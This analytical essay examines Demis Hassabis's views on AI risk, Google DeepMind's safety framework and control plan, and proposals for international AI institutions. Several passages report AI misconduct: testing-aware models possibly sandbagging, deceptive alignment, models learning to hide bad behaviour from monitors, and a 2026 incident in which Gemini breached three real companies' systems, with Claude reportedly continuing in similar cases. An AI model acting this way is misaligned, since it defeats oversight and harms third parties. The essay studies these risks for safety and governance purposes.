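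For the critical research levels, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Google found that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

OpenAI announced a similar cyber result in August 2026. It could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its own policy, having placed earlier models one level lower. The two companies define their levels differently, so the results do not show that their models are equally dangerous. But both companies' tests could no longer rule out a severe cyber risk, which is better evidence for Hassabis's concern than his remarks about power and water.

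The biological result is harder to interpret. SecureBio writes tests of what AI models know about dangerous biology, and it counts Google DeepMind among the developers that cite its work. Its *2025 in Review* nevertheless called it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. A model may answer a virologist's questions well without enabling a beginner to do the work. Google's finding about biological information is a reason to restrict that information, but it does not show how many more people could now make a weapon.

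### Criticism from outside

The Argon safety report is 217 pages long, while the model card, which summarises what the model is and how it performs, is 14. The blogger thezvi welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating. He said many scores lacked the context needed to understand them, and he accused Google of "spin" for switching which older Gemini models it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead.

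He also noted that Argon recognises much more often than its predecessors that it is being tested. He was unsure how much this affected the results, but the effect could be large, since a model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. Google considered deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment. thezvi saw a broader weakness in companies' growing tendency to run many tests and then form an overall judgement, which works only if the people in charge take safety seriously rather than just wanting to appear to. He thought the major laboratories' decisions had been reasonable so far, but that none of them would commit to anything.

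A member of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, reached a similar conclusion about the framework in a personal assessment for the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The assessment was favourable overall. It praised the tracked levels for prompting action before risks become severe, and the stronger security for taking insider threats seriously. It also identified several gaps:

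- Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, although this is the only difference between the two CBRN levels.
- The definition of the stealth level is vague, and Google does not say which tests would show that a model had reached it.
- The governance section does not say who can block a release or what happens when Google's own teams disagree.
- Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not commit to when it will do so or what it will show them.

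Google has to make a safety case for a critical CBRN level but not for a tracked one, so how much it has to prove depends on an undefined word.

Google (2026) fills in some of this in an update on its responsible-AI work, which names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. The update does not explain how the forum settles disputes. According to the safety report, Google also had independent testers examine Argon in all three misuse domains. It did so by choice, and the framework would let it involve fewer outsiders next time. Google acknowledges in the framework that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". That may seem candid, but readers who do not trust Google have few ways to check its judgement, which is the strongest argument for testing by an outside body before release.

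### Bioresilience: defences outside the model

If an open-weight model could help with biological weapons, filters and trusted-user schemes would offer little protection. Defenders would have to rely on stopping the weapon or limiting the outbreak. On 16 July 2026, two days after Hassabis published his essay, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs set out a programme that includes some of these defences. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) described it as a bet that the models that could create new biological risks can also help prevent them.

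Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) reports that the two companies had more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. It divides the work into preventing misuse, detecting outbreaks and responding to them.

Google DeepMind's biologists and outside partners test its models for dangerous uses. The company is also trying to adapt SynthID, which places a hidden mark in AI-generated material, for biological sequences. Laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, and a supplier that found the mark could examine the order more closely. The method is still in development and would catch only sequences from models that add the mark, so someone could evade it by using an open model that doesn't.

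Detecting a new disease works the same way whichever AI model an attacker used, and also when the disease arose naturally. One method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to choose in advance which microbe to look for. It is expensive to do widely. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, can make the analysis faster and cheaper, so that health authorities could monitor more places.

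To prepare for outbreaks, the company is giving trusted researchers its latest systems to help design vaccines and other treatments. Isomorphic has set up a unit to design drugs for governments and non-profit organisations during an outbreak. This part of the work is closest to Hassabis's own record with AlphaFold, but someone must still test the drugs, manufacture them and get them to patients while the disease spreads. Google says in its framework that one reason to protect models with dangerous weapons knowledge is that defences against some of these threats are difficult to build.

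The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, treated the programme as a test of whether Google DeepMind can govern itself. He found the description of its safeguards vague, but thought this at least partly appropriate. A detailed account would help outsiders judge the safeguards but also help attackers get round them.

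## Autonomy: staying in control of systems that act alone

Google designed its misuse safeguards to stop a dangerous user, and they presuppose a model that behaves as its developers intended. Hassabis's second worry is that the model may not. He has never set this out as a formal argument, but his statements since 2025 add up to one with four steps:

1. Developers will give AI systems more autonomy because autonomy makes them more useful.
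2. A system's goals may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. People find it harder to check a system's work as its abilities approach and then exceed their own.
4. A system that improves itself may be able to change the limits people have set for it.

If all four are true, people could lose control of a system they built and still want to use. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally fear two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it.

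### How much of the argument rests on observation

Developers are already giving systems more autonomy. In May 2026 Hassabis, then CEO, told Levin that agents had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year, according to the transcript in McDowell. An assistant that asks permission before every click saves its user little time, so part of an agent's value comes from acting without human approval. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest designing agents that consult the user before doing anything important and irreversible, though they accept that safer designs like this may sacrifice other things people want.

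The evidence that a system's goals can go wrong is more limited. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias learned in training. The technology site The Decoder highlighted their example of an assistant that is asked to buy cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to get better seats. The paper also covers *deceptive alignment*, in which a system recognises that its goals conflict with people's and hides the conflict. According to The Decoder, recent studies suggest that current language models can already do this. But a model that can deceive people in an experiment may have no general tendency to seek power.

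Google DeepMind (2025) uses an example from its own history to support the claim that oversight gets harder. When AlphaGo played Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, even Go experts did not realise how good it was. A game of Go ends within hours, and the result shows whether the strategy worked. An agent's plan for a company's finances may have no such result, or have one only after the damage is done. The idea that the difficulty will carry over from games to most of what AI systems do is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one. Researchers also disagree about what to check. Hassabis told Levin that the leading scientists could not agree on even a short list of the safeguards needed.

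The claim about self-improvement is mostly a forecast. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that the industry had reached "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents were making engineers much more productive. Systems were not yet improving on their own, but he said all the leading laboratories were focused on that goal. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research could produce better AI, which would automate more research, in a runaway loop. They base this on models of economic growth, not on anything observed in a laboratory.

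A runaway loop would not be enough for a system to change its own limits. The system would also need access to the code or training process that enforces them, and some reason to interfere. Developers can withhold that access, but they will have to grant much of it if they want AI to do their research.

### Google DeepMind's plan for keeping control

Google DeepMind published the 145-page paper by Shah and colleagues in April 2025, the month of Hassabis's Time interview. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) discussed the paper in the context of a split in the AI world. The Trump administration and many industry leaders were determined to beat China to AGI, while many of the researchers working on it feared releasing it before anyone could control it.

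Shah and colleagues deal only with severe harm, which they define as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They have in mind a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the ways such a system could cause harm into four areas:

| Risk area | What happens | Main cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm | A hostile user | A hacker gets help with attacking infrastructure |
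| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm its developer did not intend | A hostile AI system | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | A complicated world | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | None given in the summary |

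These areas can overlap. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to handle most mistakes, much as it has made severe harm from human mistakes very rare. They leave out structural risks because these often need new institutions or social norms, which an AI developer cannot easily create. They chose the two areas partly by asking where a developer's technical work would help most. Hassabis has not given this reason in interviews, but it would explain why he, as head of an AI laboratory, lists the same two. Choosing risks this way leaves out some dangers because they are hard for a company to fix, however large they might be.

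Shah and colleagues reject the usual approach of releasing a product and repairing what goes wrong when the possible harm is severe, because the first failure could be the disaster. But precautions taken before there is much evidence are more likely to be useless or even counterproductive, a problem they call the *evidence dilemma*. They compare it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical calculation. The problem is much harder in AI because researchers have no comparable way to calculate what a trained model will do.

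For misuse, Google DeepMind relies on the Frontier Safety Framework. For misalignment it plans two lines of defence.

The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The trainers have to know which answers are good, and this becomes difficult once the model knows more than they do. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help. Two copies of a model could look for flaws in each other's work and explain them to a human judge, who could then penalise errors that a person alone would have missed. The trainers would also look for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those.

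The second line of defence assumes that the training has failed. The company treats the model like an employee it does not trust, restricting which systems it can reach and logging and monitoring what it does. One monitoring system, which takes little compute to run, screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. The trainers have to be careful with what the monitor finds, because if they train the model to avoid setting it off, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

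Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this work is unfinished and call it a research agenda. In April 2025 a developer could still argue that its models were safe because they couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working. A developer would then have to show that it could catch harmful behaviour in time, even if the AI systems monitoring for it were also misaligned and did not report it. Alternatively, it could try to show that training had given the model the right goals, but nobody can test every situation the model will meet.

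The best assurance would come from understanding a finished model well enough to certify it. Hassabis had asked Time how people could interpret and understand autonomous systems. Shah and other researchers at his company said the field was far from being able to certify a model this way, and that they could not yet understand such systems well enough to rely on that understanding.

The plan also depends on AI abilities growing fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research. Progress could be very fast in calendar time, as long as no single step is so large that the company can't first test its safeguards on a slightly weaker system. Shah and colleagues covered only some aspects of recursive improvement, and left for later work both the new risks of superintelligence and *goal drift*, in which a system's goals change over time. Hassabis had asked for guardrails that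 a self-improving system could not move, and the plan goes only part of the way towards them.

A more basic objection is that work on one of the two risks could make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but they argue that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A model that reliably pursues whatever goal it is given is more useful to everyone who can give it one. Shah and colleagues count it as a benefit that their techniques could align models to "arbitrary training targets", since regulators could then choose the target, but someone who stole the weights could also choose it.

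Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid the trade-off, and they do not conclude that developers should stop working on it. They favour safeguards that are hard to break, outside controls on what a model can do, and above all good governance. Google DeepMind's second line of defence already relies on outside controls, and Shah and colleagues accept that governance is at least as important as their technical work.

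### The Gemini test of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its cyber abilities. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that examines advanced AI systems for several developers, ran the test. It used fictional companies in a closed environment that should have had no internet access, but a connection was on by mistake, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

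Google learned of the breaches at the end of July. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, it confirmed them in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, and said it had notified the authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) describes this as the first known case of a Google model breaching outside systems on its own. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had believed the companies' sites were part of the test. Google added that the model had stopped itself each time before doing further damage and had not acted against its training. The company did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

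On Google's account, the incident is poor evidence that Gemini had the wrong goals. In Shah and colleagues' terms, it was closer to a mistake than to misalignment, because the model did not identify the targets as real and stopped once it did. The reason for having two lines of defence is that one can work when the other fails, and here the first seems to have worked despite a flaw in the second.

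It is better evidence that oversight is difficult. Specialists were testing the model in an environment built to contain it, and Google still did not hear about the breaches for about two months. Google said its safeguards had worked as intended. That may be true of the model's training, but it can't be true of the isolation around the test, because by the time the model stopped, it was already inside systems it wasn't authorized to access.

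Three cases are also too few to show that Gemini can be trusted to stop. A model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three cases about one time in eight. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude, in similar incidents, did not stop after realising that it was accessing real companies. Claude's behaviour fits the claim about goals better than Gemini's does. A developer that relies on a model's restraint needs to know why Gemini stopped and Claude did not.

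Hassabis had these and similar incidents in mind when he spoke of "early warning shots" in Dublin in October. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) adds that he wanted the industry to borrow ideas from biology and the nuclear sector for securing AI systems. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes use several barriers because any one of them may fail. The comparison fits the Gemini case, in which a single wrongly enabled connection let the model out, but it is less apt for a more capable system, which, unlike a microbe, could look for weak points in the barriers.

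### How strongly Hassabis puts the danger

In May 2023, a month after becoming CEO of Google DeepMind, Hassabis endorsed the most serious version of the warning by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

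The sentence does not state how AI might cause extinction or how likely that is. People could sign it because they feared engineered pandemics, runaway systems or both. By signing it, Hassabis endorsed the view that the risk deserved attention, but not any particular account of how people might lose control of AI.

He has refused to put a number on the risk at least twice since then. In 2024, the hosts of the technology podcast *Hard Fork* asked for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. He called it "nonsense to put a probability on it", but said he knew the risk was "non-zero" and worth careful research. He gave almost the same answer at Axios' summit in December 2025, according to TeamDay's unsigned summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, and added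 that a non-zero risk demanded significant resources and attention.

"Non-zero" alone commits him to almost nothing, since it covers anything from one chance in a billion to nine in ten. He was more informative in April 2025, when he told Time that there was "still significant risk" and that the right answer lay "somewhere in the middle" between the two sides of the debate, though where the middle falls depends on whose views are counted.

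### The dispute over numbers

Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that "even the experts disagree". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI, objected that Hassabis had not said what they disagree about. In a response that thezvi reproduces, Soares wrote that the dispute was over whether the chance of total catastrophe was about 5% or at least 50%. Aaron Scher, another critic, gave the range as 5%, 40% or 90%, and specified that he meant the chance of AI killing everybody. thezvi adds that a reader new to the subject could easily think Hassabis was talking about jobs.

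That September, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several such estimates in the uproar that followed. The table adds Soares's estimate from *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a short news item that cites The Times.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
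|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Nate Soares | At least 95% | Human extinction if current trends continue |
| Demis Hassabis | "Non-zero" | Catastrophe from AI |

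Hassabis's middle position would put the risk at around 5% to 10% if it lies between people who see almost no risk and Hinton, but at nearly 50% if Soares replaces Hinton at the upper end.

High estimates extend beyond a few prominent people. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people from two academic AI conferences. 48% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. The website is clearly not a neutral source, and the survey predates ChatGPT, but the result suggests that concern was widespread among researchers before AI became a mass-market product.

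There is still a good case for refusing to give a number. The estimates in the table cover different events over different periods, so Amodei's 25% isn't necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's 10%. Nobody can check them against past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. They also depend heavily on guesses about their inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: a system has the wrong goals, its overseers miss this, and they then cannot correct it. If the three are treated as independent, someone who gives each a 37% chance arrives at about 5%, while someone who gives each an 80% chance arrives at about 51%, and no existing data could show which of them is right.

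People may also misunderstand the number. Axios points out that researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while members of the public hear it as a safety figure, like one for an aircraft. Hassabis told Levin that some of his peers were "way too certain" in what they said about AI. Amodei said in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) that he hated the term p(doom), but still gave his estimate of 25%.

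But Hassabis does give probabilities for other unprecedented events. At Davos in January 2026, he estimated a 50% chance that AI would match human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. He could reply that he can base that forecast on years of measured progress and has nothing similar for loss of control. That would be a better reason to give a wide range, such as 2% to 40%, than to give no estimate.

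Hassabis could also make a conditional forecast. For example, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said publicly that if developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Christiano gave no percentage, but other researchers can argue with his claim, and they can see from it what would have to change.

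Hassabis also needs some estimate to support his own advice. In the July essay, as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, he argued that with so much uncertainty and such high stakes, cautious optimism was "the sensible and correct strategy". Soares starts from the same uncertainty and stakes but wants a different policy, so those two premises alone cannot show which policy is right.

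Whether to slow AI development could depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a slowdown would halve the chance of catastrophe but delay cures for many diseases, and someone considers the delay as bad as an extra ten percentage points of risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the slowdown isn't worth it because it removes only 2.5 points, but at 50% it clearly is, because it removes 25.

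## The climate comparison and the calls for an IPCC, a CERN and an IAEA for AI

Hassabis won't put a number on the danger, but he has compared it with climate change, on which governments already spend a lot of effort. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported the comparison on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Hassabis, then CEO of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian that the world had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change and was living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said.

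He discussed the dangers of AI helping people make bioweapons and of superintelligent systems threatening humanity, an early version of the two risks he usually names, misuse and loss of control. He thought AGI was still a long way off and that the systems of the time were not a risk, but that the next few generations might be once they could plan and remember. He was asking governments to act before there was any evidence of damage.

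Hassabis wanted oversight to grow in stages, starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Eventually he would like "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. One day there might also be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, "which actually audits these things".

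Hassabis was less definite about the more powerful bodies. He said the world would "have to" start with scientific reports, but inspections were a "maybe". He also cautioned that none of the existing institutions was "directly applicable" to AI, although they offered valuable lessons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also called for an IPCC-style panel the week before.

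Hassabis returned to the climate comparison at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, when he told Axios that the world seemed to find it very difficult to agree on rules for AI. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué on AI safety, which critics already considered weak because nothing in it was enforceable.

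Hassabis cited climate change in 2023 as a reason to build international institutions quickly, but in 2025 he cited it as a reason to doubt that countries would. Both can be true, though they are in tension. If governments have cooperated badly on climate after decades of IPCC reports, a similar panel for AI is a modest first step. Hassabis still insisted that rules had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete. Axios noted that he had no specific plan for achieving such rules.

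### How far AI resembles climate change

AI is most like climate change in that its harms cross borders. A country that cuts its emissions still suffers from other countries' emissions, and a country with strict AI rules can still suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that began with a model built elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

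The climate comparison is much weaker on measurement. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and the rise in temperature, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Some harm from AI is also on record. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026, linked chatbots that reinforce their users' beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But a count of those cases would not show how close the world is to losing control of an AI system. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments need evidence to make good rules but may get clear evidence too late to use it. Climate policy has had a milder form of this problem,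 because physicists could at least estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon would cause.

AI should be easier to regulate than carbon emissions if the difficulty depends on how many parties have to agree. Every country burns fuel, but the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an agreement between their governments would cover most of the industry.

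That advantage is limited, because one developer outside an AI treaty might be enough to cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. Emissions add up, so a climate treaty that binds the countries producing 90% of them addresses roughly 90% of the problem. AI development may also become less concentrated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four, which many companies and some criminals could afford.

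AI is advancing much faster than the IPCC produces its assessments, which take six to seven years each. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI models can accomplish has been doubling every few months. Even if it doubled only every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over a six-year assessment cycle. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, which would be by the midpoint of an IPCC assessment that started today.

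Scientists also agree far less about AI than about climate. The IPCC draws on a mature science, and the assessment that Ho and colleagues describe used 14,000 papers. Prominent AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from about 5% to at least 95%, and some think extinction is not a serious possibility. A government that dislikes a finding about AI can therefore usually cite a distinguished researcher who disputes it, instead of having to argue with a whole discipline as it would over climate.

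The most uncomfortable part of the climate comparison for Hassabis is that AI companies, including Google, profit when governments delay AI rules, as fossil fuel companies do when governments delay climate rules. Yet Hassabis, who heads an AI laboratory, warned against delay. He may have been sincere, and a rule that binds every developer would also cost Google less than restraining itself alone. Delaying the technology itself, by contrast, would cost its developers money and, if Hassabis is right about the benefits, make patients wait longer for treatments. Cutting emissions is costly too, but other energy sources can do much of what coal does. AGI may have no such substitute, apart from specialised systems like AlphaFold.

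### The 2023 paper

Ho and colleagues published their paper in July 2023, three months before the Guardian interview. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included Yoshua Bengio and a researcher at OpenAI. They identified tasks that might need doing internationally, such as building scientific agreement, setting standards or checking that countries comply, and grouped them into four possible institutions.

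| Proposed institution | Precedents | Task | Main difficulties | Hassabis's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Little research to draw on; political pressure | "Something like the IPCC" |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Set standards, help countries apply them and possibly check compliance | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology | An IAEA, "maybe" |
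| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Spreading dangerous abilities; poor infrastructure | None |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; ITER, the fusion project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers | "A Cern for AI safety" |

Three of the four institutions match what Hassabis told the Guardian. He added the order himself, from reports to research to audits. Ho and colleagues didn't claim their grouping was the best, and in places they doubted that the institutions would work.

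Hassabis left out the Collaborative, which would share advanced AI with countries that cannot afford to build it. That fits his worry about misuse, since sharing a powerful system widely gives more people the chance to abuse it. But leaving it out makes an inspectorate harder to set up, because a country with no advanced models of its own has little reason to take on obligations if it gets nothing in return. Countries accept nuclear inspections partly because they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and Ho and colleagues suggest a similar bargain, in which countries that accept the rules gain access to safe AI.

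The paper does include other incentives. States could refuse to import AI from countries that the new organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that fail international aviation standards. This would work well against a small exporter but less well against the United States, whose models most of the world already uses.

### A panel like the IPCC

The IPCC assesses research that others have published and does none of its own. Governments fund it, help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. According to Ho and colleagues, state representatives go through the summary line by line with the scientists, who accept only changes that are consistent with the full report. The process is slow, but governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved.

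The IPCC cannot make any country cut its emissions. It aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive".

AI now has a panel of this kind, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. It has 40 members from 37 countries, serving three-year terms, and it published its preliminary report that July. Hassabis had called for such a body two years and eight months earlier. It was the least controversial of his three institutions, yet setting it up took longer than the shortest time in which he now expects AGI to arrive.

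Its co-chair Bengio described the danger in nearly the same terms as Hassabis. He said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". This is some support for Hassabis's choice of two risks, since Bengio does not run an AI company. The support isn't fully independent, though, because Bengio signed the same extinction statement as Hassabis and helped write the paper with DeepMind's researchers.

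The panel differs from the IPCC in ways meant to make it faster. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that it will report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, with less scientific review. Developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for it. Governments don't approve the panel's text, which lets it work faster but will make it easier for ministers to ignore.

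Independence from industry is harder to achieve. Four of the forty experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and industry pays for much of the research that the panel has to assess. Excluding those experts would reduce the conflict of interest, but the panel would lose some of the people who know most about the newest models. The IPCC does not depend on oil companies in this way for its knowledge of the effects of carbon dioxide.

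A panel can help with both of Hassabis's risks, but only by informing the people who make decisions. It should be most useful on loss of control, where politicians hear confident experts contradict each other, but agreement will also be hardest to reach there. Its other co-chair, Maria Ressa, told reporters that it included findings only when there was broad scientific consensus. The panel did find that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems. It is less likely to settle whether such systems will try to escape control.

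### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to rebuild science on the continent after the war and to pay for machines that no single country could afford. Chatham House counts 23 member states, which fund CERN and run it through a council. Each country sends two delegates, one representing its government and one representing science, but has one vote. CERN has no authority over anyone outside it. Its influence comes from owning equipment that physicists want to use, above all the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build.

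CERN's political record is part of its appeal. Schukraft (2004), in *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, recalls that CERN kept open one of the few channels between citizens on either side of the Iron Curtain. Schukraft worked there and was addressing possible partners, but he also reported that some 2,000 physicists from non-member states took part, about a third of all CERN's users.

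People have meant several things by a "CERN for AI". According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), the call began with the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted well-funded basic research with results that everyone could share. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a project that trains frontier models, one that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy, and one that studies how to understand and control AI systems.

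Hassabis has used the name "CERN" for two different proposals. In 2023 he wanted a CERN for AI safety, which would study safety while companies kept building AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said his dream was a place where "all the best minds in the world" would take "the final steps" to AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. A safety laboratory would not interfere with Google's business, but a joint project to build AGI would require Google and its rivals to give up, or at least share, the most valuable part of theirs.

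The case for a safety laboratory is the stronger of the two. Safety research is a public good. A company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit because its competitors can use the results, so companies are likely to do too little of it. Governments could fund the rest. A public laboratory could also compare models from different developers, which none of them can easily do alone, and produce shared tests and auditing tools. It might attract researchers who don't want to work for a technology company. Chatham House thinks a body like CERN would be better insulated from political pressure than a national laboratory, because CERN's founding convention gives it the legal protections of an intergovernmental organisation.

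The most serious of several objections concerns access. CERN owns its accelerator, but an AI laboratory would have to study models that belong to companies. Those companies would worry that visiting researchers could copy the weights or work out how to reproduce the model, and the laboratory would become an attractive target for thieves. So a body set up to reduce the risk of loss of control could increase the risk of misuse. Ho and colleagues answer that much of the work doesn't need full access. Researchers can design tests by sending a model questions over the internet, and those who study its inner workings can often use an older model. That is a reasonable answer for research on methods, but somebody still has to check whether the methods work on the newest systems.

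A CERN for safety might also take researchers away from AI developers, where they can do the most good because they see problems early and can argue for changes before release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that leading laboratories might also do less safety research of their own once a public body was doing it. Joint appointments at a company and the public laboratory would reduce the loss, but researchers paid by Google would be less independent of it.

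Chatham House raises doubts about how long a CERN for AI would take and how much it could cover. Large scientific projects tend to run late and over budget. A computing cluster is easier to expand than a particle accelerator, since an operator can add processors, but the chips are scarce. A laboratory that studies models cannot foresee every danger, because some appear only when a hospital or a bank uses a model.

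The larger project, building AGI jointly, probably depends mainly on politics. Particle physicists share their results because a new particle has little commercial value and no obvious military use. AGI, as Hassabis describes it, would transform the economy of any country that had it. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, which would have to trust each other with a technology that each fears the other will reach first. CERN's example in the Cold War is encouraging about cooperation between scientists, but it is little evidence of whether governments would share something like AGI. A joint project would at least remove the pressure to cut corners to beat a rival, provided nobody built AGI outside it.

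### What would an AI inspector count?

An IAEA for AI would go furthest, because it would check what developers do. The real agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to make sure countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its member states fund it. It cannot punish a country that cheats, but it can report the case to the UN Security Council.

The inspectors' work depends on accounting for nuclear material. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. If a country declares 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and the inspectors find 90, it has to account for the missing 10. Most laboratories and power stations that use radioactive material could not produce a bomb with it, so the inspectors can concentrate on the few places that could.

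The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in a large data centre, and only a few countries can make those chips. Ho and colleagues describe inspections of large data centres as "partly analogous" to nuclear safeguards. Developers could also register their large training runs, and automated monitoring might let inspectors check a run without learning a company's or country's secrets.

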